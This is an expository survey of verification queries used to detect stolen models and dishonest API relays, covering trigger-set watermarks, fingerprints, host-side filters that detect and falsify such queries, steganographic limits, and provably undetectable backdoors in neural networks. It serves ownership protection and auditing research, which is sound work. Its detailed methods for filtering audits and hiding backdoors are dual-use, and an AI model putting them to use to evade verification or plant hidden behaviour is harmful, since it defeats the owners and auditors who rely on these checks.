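# Verification queries that a model's host cannot filter out

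## What verification queries are and why a host would filter them

A verification query is an input that someone sends to a machine-learning model on another party's computers to learn which model is answering. The sender already knows how the model in question would reply and keeps the expected reply private. Model owners use these queries to look for unlicensed copies of their work, and auditors use them to check that a paid service runs the model it advertises. The host, the party that runs the model, may have good reason to mislead either of them. If it can recognise the queries as they arrive, it can defeat the test by treating those few inputs differently from the rest.

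Suppose a company has trained an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A customer buys a copy under a licence that forbids resale, or an employee leaks the file. Months later, a cheap online service appears that labels pictures suspiciously well. The company can only upload images and read the labels that come back, because the model runs on somebody else's machines. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) describes both routes to the copy. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also includes theft without a leak, in which a rival sends a public service many queries and trains an imitation on the replies.

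*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The same year, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders showed that it was derived from another team's work without credit. Questions put to the model helped to expose this, according to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025).

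The company in the example is the verifier, which sends the queries and judges the answers. The suspicious service is the host, which runs the tested model and sees every query that reaches it. The pictures the host's paying customers upload are ordinary inputs.

### A trigger set at work

An owner who wants to run this test usually has to prepare before releasing the model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this, and later work such as *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) still uses the same basic method.

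The owner collects 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and assigns each a random label. One image that Adi and colleagues print was labelled "automobile". This private list of queries and expected answers is called the trigger set. The owner then trains the model on the ordinary data and the trigger set together, adding two trigger images to each batch. A large neural network has far more adjustable parameters than its task requires, so it can memorise a hundred arbitrary exceptions and still perform its ordinary task.

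In symbols, let f(x) be the correct label of an input x, T the trigger set, T_L(x) the label the owner chose for a trigger image, and ε a small tolerance. The marked model M has to meet two conditions:

- for ordinary inputs, Pr[M(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε;
- for inputs in T, Pr[M(x) ≠ T_L(x)] ≤ ε.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model labelled 93.81% of the test images correctly, and an unmarked model 93.42%. The marked model gave the expected label for every image in the trigger set. The unmarked model did so for 7.0% of them, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten labels, and for 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

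To verify ownership, the owner sends the trigger images and computes the match rate, which is the share of verification queries that receive the expected answer. The owner claims the model if the match rate is at least 1 − ε. The tolerance ε allows for answers that change when a thief retrains the copy slightly. The number of images needed depends on the number of labels and on how much the host interferes.

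A high match rate would not convince a judge by itself, since anyone could feed odd pictures to a model, write down its answers and present them as a long-held secret. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment. The owner publishes in advance a sealed version of the images and labels, which nobody else can read and the owner cannot later change. Opening the seal proves the claim, but anyone who sees the images and labels can then retrain the model on them and erase the mark. The basic scheme therefore suits a dispute before an honest court better than repeated public tests.

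Its weak point is that it uses abstract art, which few people pay a photo-labelling service to label. In the same year, Hitaj and Mancini built a filter, a procedure by which the host flags suspected verification queries and changes their answers. Using five well-known image networks in turn as the stolen model, they distinguished suspect images from clean ones with 93% to 96% accuracy. Their filter returns a random label for each flagged image. They advised against refusing to answer, since a refusal could make the owner suspicious. With l possible labels, a flagged query gets the expected answer with probability 1/l, which leaves the owner with little evidence.

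That single figure mixes two kinds of error. The detection rate is the share of verification queries that the filter flags, and it determines whether the owner's test still works. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the filter flags by mistake. These mistakes are a problem for the host because each one gives a customer a random label. Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, found the same weakness in several other early schemes. The trigger images differed so much from ordinary ones that a thief could easily train a detector to separate them.

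### Watermarks, fingerprints and access

Adi and colleagues put a watermark into their classifier, which is behaviour that an owner deliberately trains into a model to recognise it later. A fingerprint, in the older usage, needs no such training. The owner searches a finished model for inputs on which it behaves differently from other models, and records the query and answer pairs. These inputs have often been adversarial examples, which contain small changes calculated to make a model err.

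Usage has since drifted and now varies between papers. Xu and colleagues observe that work on language models now also uses "fingerprint" for trained-in marks, and they separate "intrinsic" fingerprints from "invasive" ones. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) counts the trained-in kind as watermarks, whatever their inventors call them. Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprint" for a different mark in each customer's copy that shows who leaked it. Work on language models mostly uses the broad sense, in which a fingerprint is a set of query and answer pairs that identifies a model, whether the owner found the pairs in it or put them there. Text watermarks, by contrast, mark what a model writes, so that someone can later trace a passage to a machine.

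Verifiers also differ in their access to the model. A verifier with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A verifier with black-box access can only submit inputs and read answers, sometimes just a label with no probability attached. If someone copies a classifier and runs it behind a paid service, the original's owner has only black-box access to the copy. Verification queries are designed for this situation, but the host can try to filter them because every question and answer passes through its software.

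### What the host knows

A verification query arrives at the host like any other upload, with no label, and the verifier keeps the expected answer secret. The host has to guess whether an upload is a verification query from the input itself, how its model responds, or the pattern of requests around it.

Careful designers assume that the host guesses well. For language models, Nasery and colleagues assume that the host has the weights and can run or alter the model as it likes. It knows the published method and could produce similar queries itself, but it does not know the random choices that went into the verifier's actual queries. They also assume that the host has no other model of equal quality, since a host that had one would hardly need the stolen model. *VertMark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for specialised language models, similarly assumes that an adversary may know the general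 mechanism but has neither the owner's secret nor the trigger set. Hitaj and Mancini also assume that the host has a small set of clean images close to the training data, which is a modest assumption because any service with customers regularly collects ordinary inputs.

A host that knows how the queries are made can generate thousands of them and train a filter on them. An adaptive test imitates this by having the evaluator build a detector with the same knowledge. Escaping a detector designed for something else is only weak evidence that a query is hard to filter. When Nasery and colleagues wrote tailored attacks against ten published fingerprinting schemes, the best attack on each made between 65% and 100% of the queries fail, and for eight of the ten it reached 100%. Some of those attacks filter the incoming query and others tamper with the reply.

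Even if a host cannot identify verification queries, it can try to remove the watermark by training the model further or cutting away parts of the network. It can also put several stolen models behind one interface and return the majority label, and hiding the queries does not help against this. When Hitaj and Mancini did this with seven classifiers of handwritten digits, each owner could confirm, on average, at most about a quarter of its trigger set.

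### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Designers often describe their queries as stealthy, or indistinguishable from normal traffic. These terms can refer to any of three properties, and a query may have one without the others.

A verification query may look normal to a person. Li and Zhang call a watermark "blind" when the human eye cannot perceive it. This helps if the host employs people to review its traffic. But a filter is a program, which can detect a faint, regular pattern spread over thousands of pixels that no person would notice.

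A verification query may be statistically close to ordinary inputs, so that even an algorithm cannot tell them apart. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely with a game. A coin flip decides whether an input comes from the ordinary distribution or from the verifier's generator, and a detector that sees the input guesses its source correctly with probability 1/2 + γ. The queries are undetectable if γ stays small for every detector within a given limit on computation. The paper's definition of a watermark applies this test to the whole batch of queries at once, which is stricter because a hundred inputs that each pass alone can be detectable as a group.

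Experimenters more often report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random verification query as more suspicious than a random ordinary input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For text, a common suspicion score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. Strings of random-looking characters have much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences.

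Lastly, the answer must not arouse suspicion. The host sees the reply before the customer does, and because it has the weights, it can also see how much probability the model assigned to that reply. Chain&Hash, a fingerprinting scheme from 2024, trains the model to answer each of a set of uncommon natural-language questions with a random word. The questions could pass for a customer's, but the model has memorised the replies and assigns them abnormally high probability. Nasery and colleagues used that to suppress the expected word in 95% of cases, while reducing the model's benchmark performance by less than 6%. An unaltered photograph of a cat with the secret label "truck" runs a similar risk, because a second classifier would contradict the answer.

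### The tension

Every verification query carries a secret signal that makes it evidence, such as a hidden pattern, a chosen wrong label, or the choice of that query over another. The model has to respond to this signal for its answer to prove anything, but the host's filter must not detect it. Li and Zhang faced this conflict with their image generator. They did not want it to reproduce the original pictures perfectly, because they needed a tiny difference between trigger images and ordinary ones. A smaller difference protected better against filters but made the watermark less reliable.

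Verification queries are hard to hide from a host that has the model's weights. If the model responds to the signal in a query, the host can use the model itself to detect that signal. Hitaj and Mancini built their filter from the stolen network's own layers and reported preliminary signs that trigger inputs produce unusual activity inside the network. The verifier's remaining advantage is that the host does not know which of countless possible signals to look for.

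Theory shows that this advantage can suffice, though it promises nothing for a particular task. Głuch and colleagues prove that for every classification task that a learner can master, at least one of the following exists:

- a watermark whose queries the host cannot detect and whose mark it cannot remove;
- an adversarial defence, meaning a procedure that lets the host either answer almost correctly or notice that it is under test, without crying wolf on ordinary inputs;
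- a transferable attack, meaning queries that look ordinary and yet fool every model of a given size.

A transferable attack doesn't help a verifier, because queries that fool every model can't identify a particular one. The theorem guarantees the watermark only against a host whose computing budget is smaller than roughly the square root of the compute needed to learn the task, so the guarantee doesn't cover a host that could have trained the model itself.

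### When the verifier is an auditor

The same problem arises where nobody has stolen a model. Many people use large language models through relays, which are companies that resell access to well-known models through an API. An API is an interface that lets one program send prompts to another and receive replies. *KBF* (2026) points out that a relay can send some or all requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the advertised one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls this full substitution when it affects all requests and mixed routing when it affects only some.

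Some evidence supports the suspicion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial relays used in 187 academic papers and audited three of them closely. Of 24 endpoints, each offering one named model, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the relays. The researchers caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't establish it, and that poor scores can have other causes. An earlier audit, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compared the output of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with that of the published weights in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Either compression of the model or substitution of another could explain such a difference.

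An auditor normally has no say in how the model is trained, so there is no watermark to look for. The expected answers come from the official service or a trusted copy, and the secret signal is the auditor's choice of prompts. A cheating relay wants verification queries to return the expected answers, whereas a thief wants them not to. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that a provider can spot specially constructed audit prompts and pass them to the model it claims to serve.

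A relay also loses less than a thief when its filter flags a customer by mistake. The thief's customer gets a wrong answer and may leave, whereas the relay's customer gets the model they paid for, and the relay loses only what it would have saved on that request. The relay can therefore flag a large part of its traffic, so even a slightly unusual prompt may be enough to get a response from the genuine model.

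## How much filtering a verification can survive

If the host's filter misses some of the verification queries, a verifier who sends enough of them can still recognise the model from the answers to those that get through. The more queries the verifier can send, the less well hidden they need to be.

### The match rate behind a filter

Take a classifier with L labels that, left alone, gives the expected answer to a share r of the verification queries. The host adds a filter with detection rate d and returns a random label for every query it flags. With probability 1 − d the filter misses a query, and the model then gives the expected answer with probability r. With probability d the filter catches it, and the random label is the expected one with probability 1/L. The match rate under filtering is therefore

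r(1 − d) + d/L.

Realistic values come from *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, in which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with 250 rotated pictures as the trigger set. The match rate was 95.47% when every trigger had the same wrong label and 92.27% when the labels were random. An unmarked network matched 9.20% of the time. So let r = 0.95, L = 10, and the innocent match rate (that of an unrelated model) be 0.10. The formula becomes 0.95 − 0.85d.

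The verifier counts the matches and claims the model if there are more than some threshold. Suppose it wants to accuse an innocent host with probability at most 0.001 and to recognise its own model with probability at least 0.95, which statisticians call the power of the test. Write p₀ for the innocent match rate and p₁ for the match rate under filtering. The usual normal approximation gives the number of queries as

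n = [(3.09·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.645·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where 3.09 and 1.645 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.001 and 0.05.

| Detection rate d | Match rate under filtering | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 0.185 | 340 |
| 0.95 | 0.1425 | 1,250 |
| 0.99 | 0.1085 | 28,600 |

The approximation is rough for small numbers. At d = 0.5, an exact binomial calculation gives 22 queries instead of 17, and eight or more matches support the claim. With no filter, five queries are enough, and four matches support the claim.

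The required n rises steeply with d because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two match rates, which is 0.85(1 − d). When a host improves its filter from d = 0.90 to d = 0.99, a tenth as many queries get through, and the verifier needs about 84 times as many.

The formula also gives the highest detection rate that a trigger set of a given size can tolerate. For a set of 100 images, the size that Adi and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.80. For 1,000 images, it is about 0.94. Sending the same image again does not help much, since a filter that caught it once will probably catch it again. Verifiers also have reasons to keep the number of queries low. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, point out that an owner may have to check many services and cannot send many queries to each.

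Their test accepts a claim only if the match rate exceeds a threshold close to 1, and Adi and colleagues use a similar threshold, 1 − ε. A filter that catches half the queries defeats both tests, because it lowers the match rate to 0.525. Yet 52 matches in 100 would be overwhelming evidence for the claim when an unrelated model is expected to produce ten. A verifier who expects filtering should set the threshold just far enough above an unrelated model's match rate to keep false accusations rare.

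The host can also lower the match rate r by tampering with the model, which compounds the effect of filtering. After Hu and colleagues trained their randomly labelled network further, its match rate fell from 92.27% to 16.13%. At that rate, the verifier would need about 625 queries with no filter, and about 2,300 if a filter caught half of them.

### A host that avoids the model's own answer

Random labels are not the host's best reply, since one in ten still turns out to be the expected one. The host can see what its model would have answered, and for a flagged query that is probably the expected answer. It can pick at random among the other L − 1 labels instead. A flagged query then matches only if the model would have missed the expected answer and the replacement happens to hit it, which gives

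r(1 − d) + d(1 − r)/(L − 1).

At d = 0.5 this makes little difference. The match rate is 0.478, and the verifier needs 22 queries by the normal approximation, compared with 17. At d = 0.9 the match rate is 0.095 + 0.005 = 0.10, the same as an innocent model's, so counting matches cannot distinguish the two models, however many queries the verifier sends. Setting the formula equal to 1/L shows that this happens at d = 1 − 1/L, whatever the value of r. The critical detection rate is 0.90 with ten labels and 0.99 with a hundred, so a verifier can tolerate a higher detection rate on tasks with many labels.

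Above that rate, filtering exposes a careless host. At d = 0.99 the match rate drops to 0.015, and about 180 queries would show that this is too low for an innocent model. A host that knows how the match rate is calculated can keep it at 0.10 by avoiding the model's answer only some of the time.

All of this depends on the innocent match rate, which is not always 1/L. If the expected answer is a deliberately wrong label for an easy picture, an accurate unrelated model will almost never give it. The verifier should measure the rate on independently trained models before sending any queries.

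### What filtering costs the host

Verification queries are rare in a service's traffic, but rarity alone does not protect them from filtering. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a verification query, and the host's filter catches a fraction d = 0.95 of these queries with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 0.95 verification queries on average and about 10 ordinary inputs. Only 0.95/10.95, or about 9%, of its flags are correct, but it still catches 95% of the verification queries.

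The host only changes a label when it flags a query, so this result does less harm than it would if each flag started an investigation. Ten customers in 10,000 get a random answer, and one of those is right by luck. A classifier with 93.8% accuracy, like the one Adi and colleagues marked, would fall to about 93.7%. Hardly any customer would notice, but the verifier would need 1,250 queries instead of five.

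If verification queries were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, but the customers would be no worse off. The verifier would gain nothing either, because the match rate does not depend on the share of verification queries in the traffic.

The verifier does benefit when the host can catch its queries only by also flagging many ordinary inputs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the same classifier's accuracy would fall from 93.8% to 89.6%, which could drive customers away. So a detection rate means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it. How many false positives a host will accept depends on its business, and a relay can tolerate far more than a thief can. Some filters also do less harm to ordinary inputs. Namba and Sakuma's filter tries to clean a suspect image, for instance by removing a logo, and then has the model label the result, so an ordinary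 image flagged by mistake may well keep its correct label.

### The limit on every filter

The similarity between verification queries and ordinary inputs limits how well any filter can tell them apart. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary inputs and Q that of verification queries. If a filter flags the set of inputs A, its false-positive rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A).

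The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all inputs x.

Any filter's detection rate therefore exceeds its false-positive rate by at most TV(P, Q). Suppose 50% of a service's ordinary pictures show animals, 30% vehicles and 20% buildings, while the verifier's are 30% animals, 50% vehicles and 20% buildings. If nothing else distinguishes them, the total variation distance is 0.2. The best filter flags every vehicle, which catches 50% of the verification queries and wrongly flags 30% of the ordinary ones. In the coin-flip game of Głuch and colleagues, the best possible detector guesses right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.6 here.

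At the other extreme, the distance is 1 when no verification query could be an ordinary input, so a perfect filter exists. Hu and colleagues observe that early trigger sets, which used superimposed logos and noise patterns, often had no overlap with clean inputs.

Nobody can compute the total variation distance for real photographs or prompts directly, since that would require the probability of every possible input. A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is often easier to work with:

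KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, over inputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the input's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. It is infinite if P produces some input that Q never does.

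Pinsker's inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2), connects the two measures and holds for the divergence in either direction. In the picture example, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.102 nats, so the bound is 0.226, just above the true distance of 0.2.

This lets a verifier set a requirement before it builds anything. If the host accepts 0.1% false positives, a total variation distance of at most 0.799 keeps its detection rate at or below 0.80, and a divergence of at most 1.28 nats guarantees that distance. This requirement is loose, but it holds only if the host judges every input separately.

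### From one query to a set

A host may recognise a group of queries that it could not recognise one by one. KL divergence is useful here because it adds across independent inputs, so the divergence for n of them is n times the divergence for one.

Suppose each query has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from ordinary inputs. For a single query, Pinsker's inequality limits the filter's advantage (its detection rate minus its false-positive rate) to √0.01 = 0.1. For 100 queries, the total divergence is 2 nats and the bound is 1, which gives no protection. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter for large divergences but still allows an advantage of 0.93. To bring the bound for the whole set down to 0.1, the total must be 0.02 nats, or 0.0002 per query, a hundredth of the original divergence.

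These are upper limits, and a real filter may fall well short of them, but a simple case shows that the danger is real. Suppose the host measures one feature that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in ordinary inputs, and its mean is 0.2 higher in verification queries. The divergence is exactly 0.02 nats. A host that accepts 5% false positives catches 7.4% of single queries. If it averages the feature over sets of 100 inputs from the same customer, it catches 64% of the verification sets. With a shift of 0.02, or 0.0002 nats, it catches only 7.4% of those sets.

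The sample sizes above also assume that the filter catches or misses each query independently, which isn't true if the host detects a whole set. A host that becomes suspicious of an account can alter every answer it gives to that account, so sending more queries from the same account won't help. If the host catches one set in ten, about one test in ten fails outright, however many queries each contains.

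Queries can be easier to filter out when they depend on one another. If the verifier writes all its prompts from one template, or adds the same faint pattern to every image, the queries share something that a host can look for, and the divergence of the set can exceed the sum of the individual queries' divergences. To exploit this, the host must first know which inputs belong together, and the verifier can make that harder by spreading them over accounts and time.

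### What steganography adds

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message's existence rather than its content, and its researchers faced this problem long before verification queries. In their standard example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to exchange an escape plan in letters that a warden reads, without the warden noticing that there is a plan. Here, the model's host is the warden. The ordinary letter or picture is called the cover, and the version containing a hidden message is called the stego object.

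Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test of whether an object is an innocent cover or contains something secret. If P_C and P_S are the distributions of these two kinds of object, the system is ε-secure when KL(P_C‖P_S) is at most ε, and perfectly secure when the distributions are the same. (This ε is measured in nats and is unrelated to the tolerance in a trigger-set test.) By Pinsker's inequality, no filter's advantage can exceed √(ε/2). The limit is tighter for a host that never flags an ordinary input, which can catch at most a share 1 − e^(−ε) of verification queries, or about 2% when ε = 0.02.

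Cachin assumes a passive adversary, which observes messages and decides whether they contain hidden information but does not alter them. A model's host can also blur every image or paraphrase every prompt, without trying to tell verification queries from ordinary ones. A security definition that assumes a passive adversary offers no protection against such changes.

Cachin proved that secure schemes exist for covers that satisfy certain conditions. Nobody has an exact model of photographic covers, as *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) notes, so every practical scheme for photographs is imperfect. The square-root law describes how much an imperfect scheme can hide. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) used four detection methods to measure detectability for various payloads and cover sizes. At a fixed level of risk, the amount that could be hidden grew approximately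 with the square root of the cover size, rather than in proportion to it.

A short derivation by Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, shows where the root comes from. Let the cover be n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability p. Alice replaces a share β of them with message bits that equal 1 with a different probability q. For small β the divergence between cover and stego object is approximately

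nβ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

The divergence grows in proportion to the cover's length, n, and to the square of β, the share of bits replaced. To hold it constant as n grows, Alice must reduce β in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of bits she replaces, βn, grows only as √n. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, replacing 1,000 bits out of 10,000 gives a divergence of about 2 nats. In a cover of a million bits, which is 100 times as long, she can replace 10,000 bits, only 10 times as many, for the same divergence.

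If β shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a warden who only counts the ones will eventually detect the message with an arbitrarily low error rate. If β shrinks faster, the divergence goes to zero. Coding that also conveys information through the choice of which bits to change raises the capacity to about √n·log n, which still grows more slowly than n.

Real pixels are not independent bits. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Filler sets out the assumptions of the proof:

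- the embedding changes each element independently, by the same random rule;
- the cover is a stationary Markov chain in which any value can follow any other;
- the scheme is not perfectly secure.

The warden also knows the embedding method and the distribution of covers, though Filler adds that partial knowledge of the distribution is enough if the warden can build a detector that works at all. He reproduces an experiment on JPEG images that held the detector's error at 10% or 25% and searched for the largest payload. That payload grew in proportion to the cover size raised to the power 0.53 or 0.54.

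*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) questions whether the law is universal. It recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because other models of the problem allow hidden capacity to grow in proportion to n. The disagreement is over which embedding methods are realistic.

The law is a guide for verifiers who make queries by altering ordinary inputs. The alteration only has to carry a pattern strong enough for the model to respond to, not a long message. A larger image has more room for the pattern, but the room grows more slowly than the number of pixels. The law also applies to a batch of n images, where the total payload can grow only with √n, so the payload in each image has to shrink as the batch grows. A verifier who sends more queries to overcome a filter therefore has to make the pattern in each one fainter, which may lower r. The law does not limit queries drawn unaltered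 from the ordinary distribution, because their divergence is zero.

### Filters with limited computing power

Bounds based on total variation and KL divergence apply to every possible filter, including ones that no computer could run. Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if the total variation distance between them is negligible. They are computationally indistinguishable if no algorithm with realistic computing resources can tell them apart, even though one with unlimited time might.

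*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, defines hidden communication in these terms. The warden may first draw any number of ordinary samples. It then receives either messages with hidden content or ordinary ones, and outputs a single bit. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases. If 1 means "flag", this is again the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The definition considers only wardens within a given limit on running time and number of queries.

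The construction hides bits by choosing among ordinary messages, without altering them. Alice and Bob share a secret key and a counter. The key selects a pseudorandom function, which assigns each possible message a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. To send a 1, Alice draws ordinary messages until she finds one whose bit is 1, then sends it. This takes about two draws on average. She then advances the counter and does the same for the next bit. Bob applies the function to each message to recover the bits.

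A warden with unlimited time could try every key until one turned the messages into sensible text. A realistic warden doesn't have the time, and Hopper and colleagues prove that any warden able to detect the hidden content could also break the pseudorandom function. A verifier can hide the secret in its choice of ordinary inputs, leaving no alteration for a filter to find.

The proof requires that Alice can draw independent samples from a perfect source of ordinary messages as often as she needs. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions, because a human source may be unable to supply independent draws. They also warn that an enemy might detect hidden messages from their timing. A verifier has the further problem that ordinary inputs come from the host's customers, and the host sees them but the verifier usually doesn't. Test images that match CIFAR-10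 photographs perfectly in their statistics may still stand out among uploads from mobile phones.

### A hidden change in the model and a hidden query

Unlike the warden in the prison story, who does not own Bob, the host has the model that responds to the secret signal. If the model's weights reveal the signal, the distribution Q in the bounds above must be the distribution of queries as it appears to someone who holds those weights. A pattern that looks like noise to everyone else may be obvious to the host.

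Cryptographers have proved strong results about a related question, whether a backdoor in a model can be detected. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a special input activates, and a trained-in watermark is a backdoor with a benign purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier, so that nobody who can only query the model can find it. For certain simple learning methods, the paper constructs backdoors that remain undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. Both results are about distinguishing an altered model from a clean one, and they do not establish that the inputs that activate the backdoor look ordinary.

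The watermark in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) shows how much the two properties can differ. The owner writes a short message and its digital signature into the least significant bits of an image's pixels. A small program beside the classifier reads those bits and changes the label if the signature is valid. Only the owner can produce valid signatures, and the researchers prove that the watermark is undetectable to anyone with black-box access.

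A host that has stolen the complete system also has the program that checks signatures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that, for the signature construction in general, anyone who inspects the weights can easily find this program. The host could run the same check that makes the evidence convincing on every upload and flag each picture with a valid signature. Its detection rate would be close to 1 and its false-positive rate close to 0, although it could never forge a signature itself.

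Hiding the change from someone who holds the weights is much harder. Eggen and colleagues explain that the existing proof for neural networks covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and assumes that it is hard to find a sparse direction hidden in high-dimensional noise. They build a similar backdoor into two modern image networks, where it resists five known defences. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this backdoor is undetectable.

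Any such proof also depends on what counts as a clean model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) requires the reference distribution to consist of models without a backdoor, but does not require it to be the distribution that ordinary training produces. Eggen and colleagues object to a proof that compares the altered network with copies of the original with random noise added, because ordinary training does not produce such copies.

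The queries may reveal a change that nobody can find in the weights. In the construction that Eggen and colleagues adapt, the trigger is the same secret direction added to each input. A host that cannot extract that direction from the model might still find it by comparing enough inputs that contain it.

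## How filters recognise conspicuous image queries

The inventors of the first trigger sets tested them against thieves who retrain a stolen model or cut away part of its network. Namba and Sakuma pointed out in 2019 that those tests left out a host that examines and alters the queries. Such a host could easily pick out most of the early queries.

### What the early queries looked like

Abstract art was one choice among several. Namba and Sakuma reproduced five other kinds of query, here with examples for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs:

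- a photograph with a logo or symbol stamped on it, such as a ship with the word "test" across it and the label "airplane";
- a photograph with random noise added, again with the label "airplane";
- an image from another subject, such as a handwritten digit 1 with the label "airplane";
- an image of pure random noise with a random label;
- an adversarial example with its correct label, such as a frog altered so that the model calls it a deer. The owner retrains the model to answer "frog", and expects other models to go on making the mistake.

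Adi and colleagues chose abstract pictures that differed as much as possible from one another. Hitaj and Mancini explain that, because of this variety, a thief who obtained some of the pictures could infer nothing about the rest. The variety does not stop a filter, which only has to detect that the pictures are not photographs.

The owner can make a new query by stamping a logo on any photograph, but the model has to learn the logo itself. In Namba and Sakuma's CIFAR-10 experiment, this took 40,478 stamped photographs, compared with 30 images for pure noise or adversarial examples. Every query also carries the same logo, so a host can learn to recognise it too.

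### A classifier trained on both kinds

Hitaj and Mancini trained their filter on equal numbers of clean photographs and abstract images. They generated some of the abstract images with a program and found others online.

They removed the output layer of the stolen network and passed every image through the remaining layers. This turns each image into a list of features, the numbers the network would normally use to compute the image's label. They then trained a small network with layers of 512, 256 and 2 units to tell the two kinds of list apart. Training took 50 passes over the data, each under two seconds on an ordinary laptop, so the host could train the filter in less than two minutes.

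The filter's accuracy of 93% to 96% doesn't quite support Hitaj and Mancini's conclusion that fewer than 10% of the trigger images would get through. If the test set was balanced like the training data, 93% accuracy means the share of trigger images the filter misses and the share of customers' photographs it flags add up to 14%. The two shares could be 7% each, or the filter could catch every trigger image and flag 14% of the photographs.

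The stolen network's own features work well for recognising these queries. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) marked a network with abstract images, mapped its internal activity, and found that the triggers and the clean photographs activated separate regions. A network with spare capacity can store memorised triggers apart from what it uses to process ordinary images, which makes them easy to find for anyone who can inspect its internal activity.

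The method came from research on telling computer graphics from camera photographs, and the filter largely learned that difference. Hitaj and Mancini also added digitally altered photographs to the training data, to cover owners who use those as queries instead. A host that trains its filter this way has to anticipate each kind of query.

### Autoencoders

Namba and Sakuma's filter needs no examples of verification queries. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then redraws the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary inputs becomes good at redrawing those and tends to do worse on anything else. For an image x, the reconstruction error is

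E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the original pixels and the redrawn ones. The filter flags an image if this error is too large.

It also compares the model's answers to the two versions. Suppose the owner stamped "TEST" on a photograph of a dog and trained the model to call it a cat. If the autoencoder wipes out the word, the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Let p and q be the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels before and after redrawing, and let m be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence,

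JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

is zero when the answers are identical and grows as they move apart. The filter flags an image if either the error or the divergence exceeds its threshold. Namba and Sakuma set each threshold at the 95th percentile for ordinary images, so that each rule flags 5% of them.

They tested the filter on ResNet-32, an image network with 32 layers, using four datasets: handwritten digits, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The host had between 1% and 10% as many images as the full training set, and none that the owner had used. Namba and Sakuma reasoned that a host with many more could train a good model of its own and would have no need to steal one. The combined rule flagged these shares of the verification queries:

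| Query | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey "test" | 100% | 14% | 98% | 92% |
| Blue "test" | – | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Symbol | 100% | 37% | 98% | 91% |
| Grey heart | 100% | 21% | 99% | 96% |
| Red heart | – | 10% | 98% | 99% |
| Added noise | 49% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Pure noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated subject | 28% | 12% | 27% | 4% |
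| Adversarial example | 23% | 3% | 100% | 47% |

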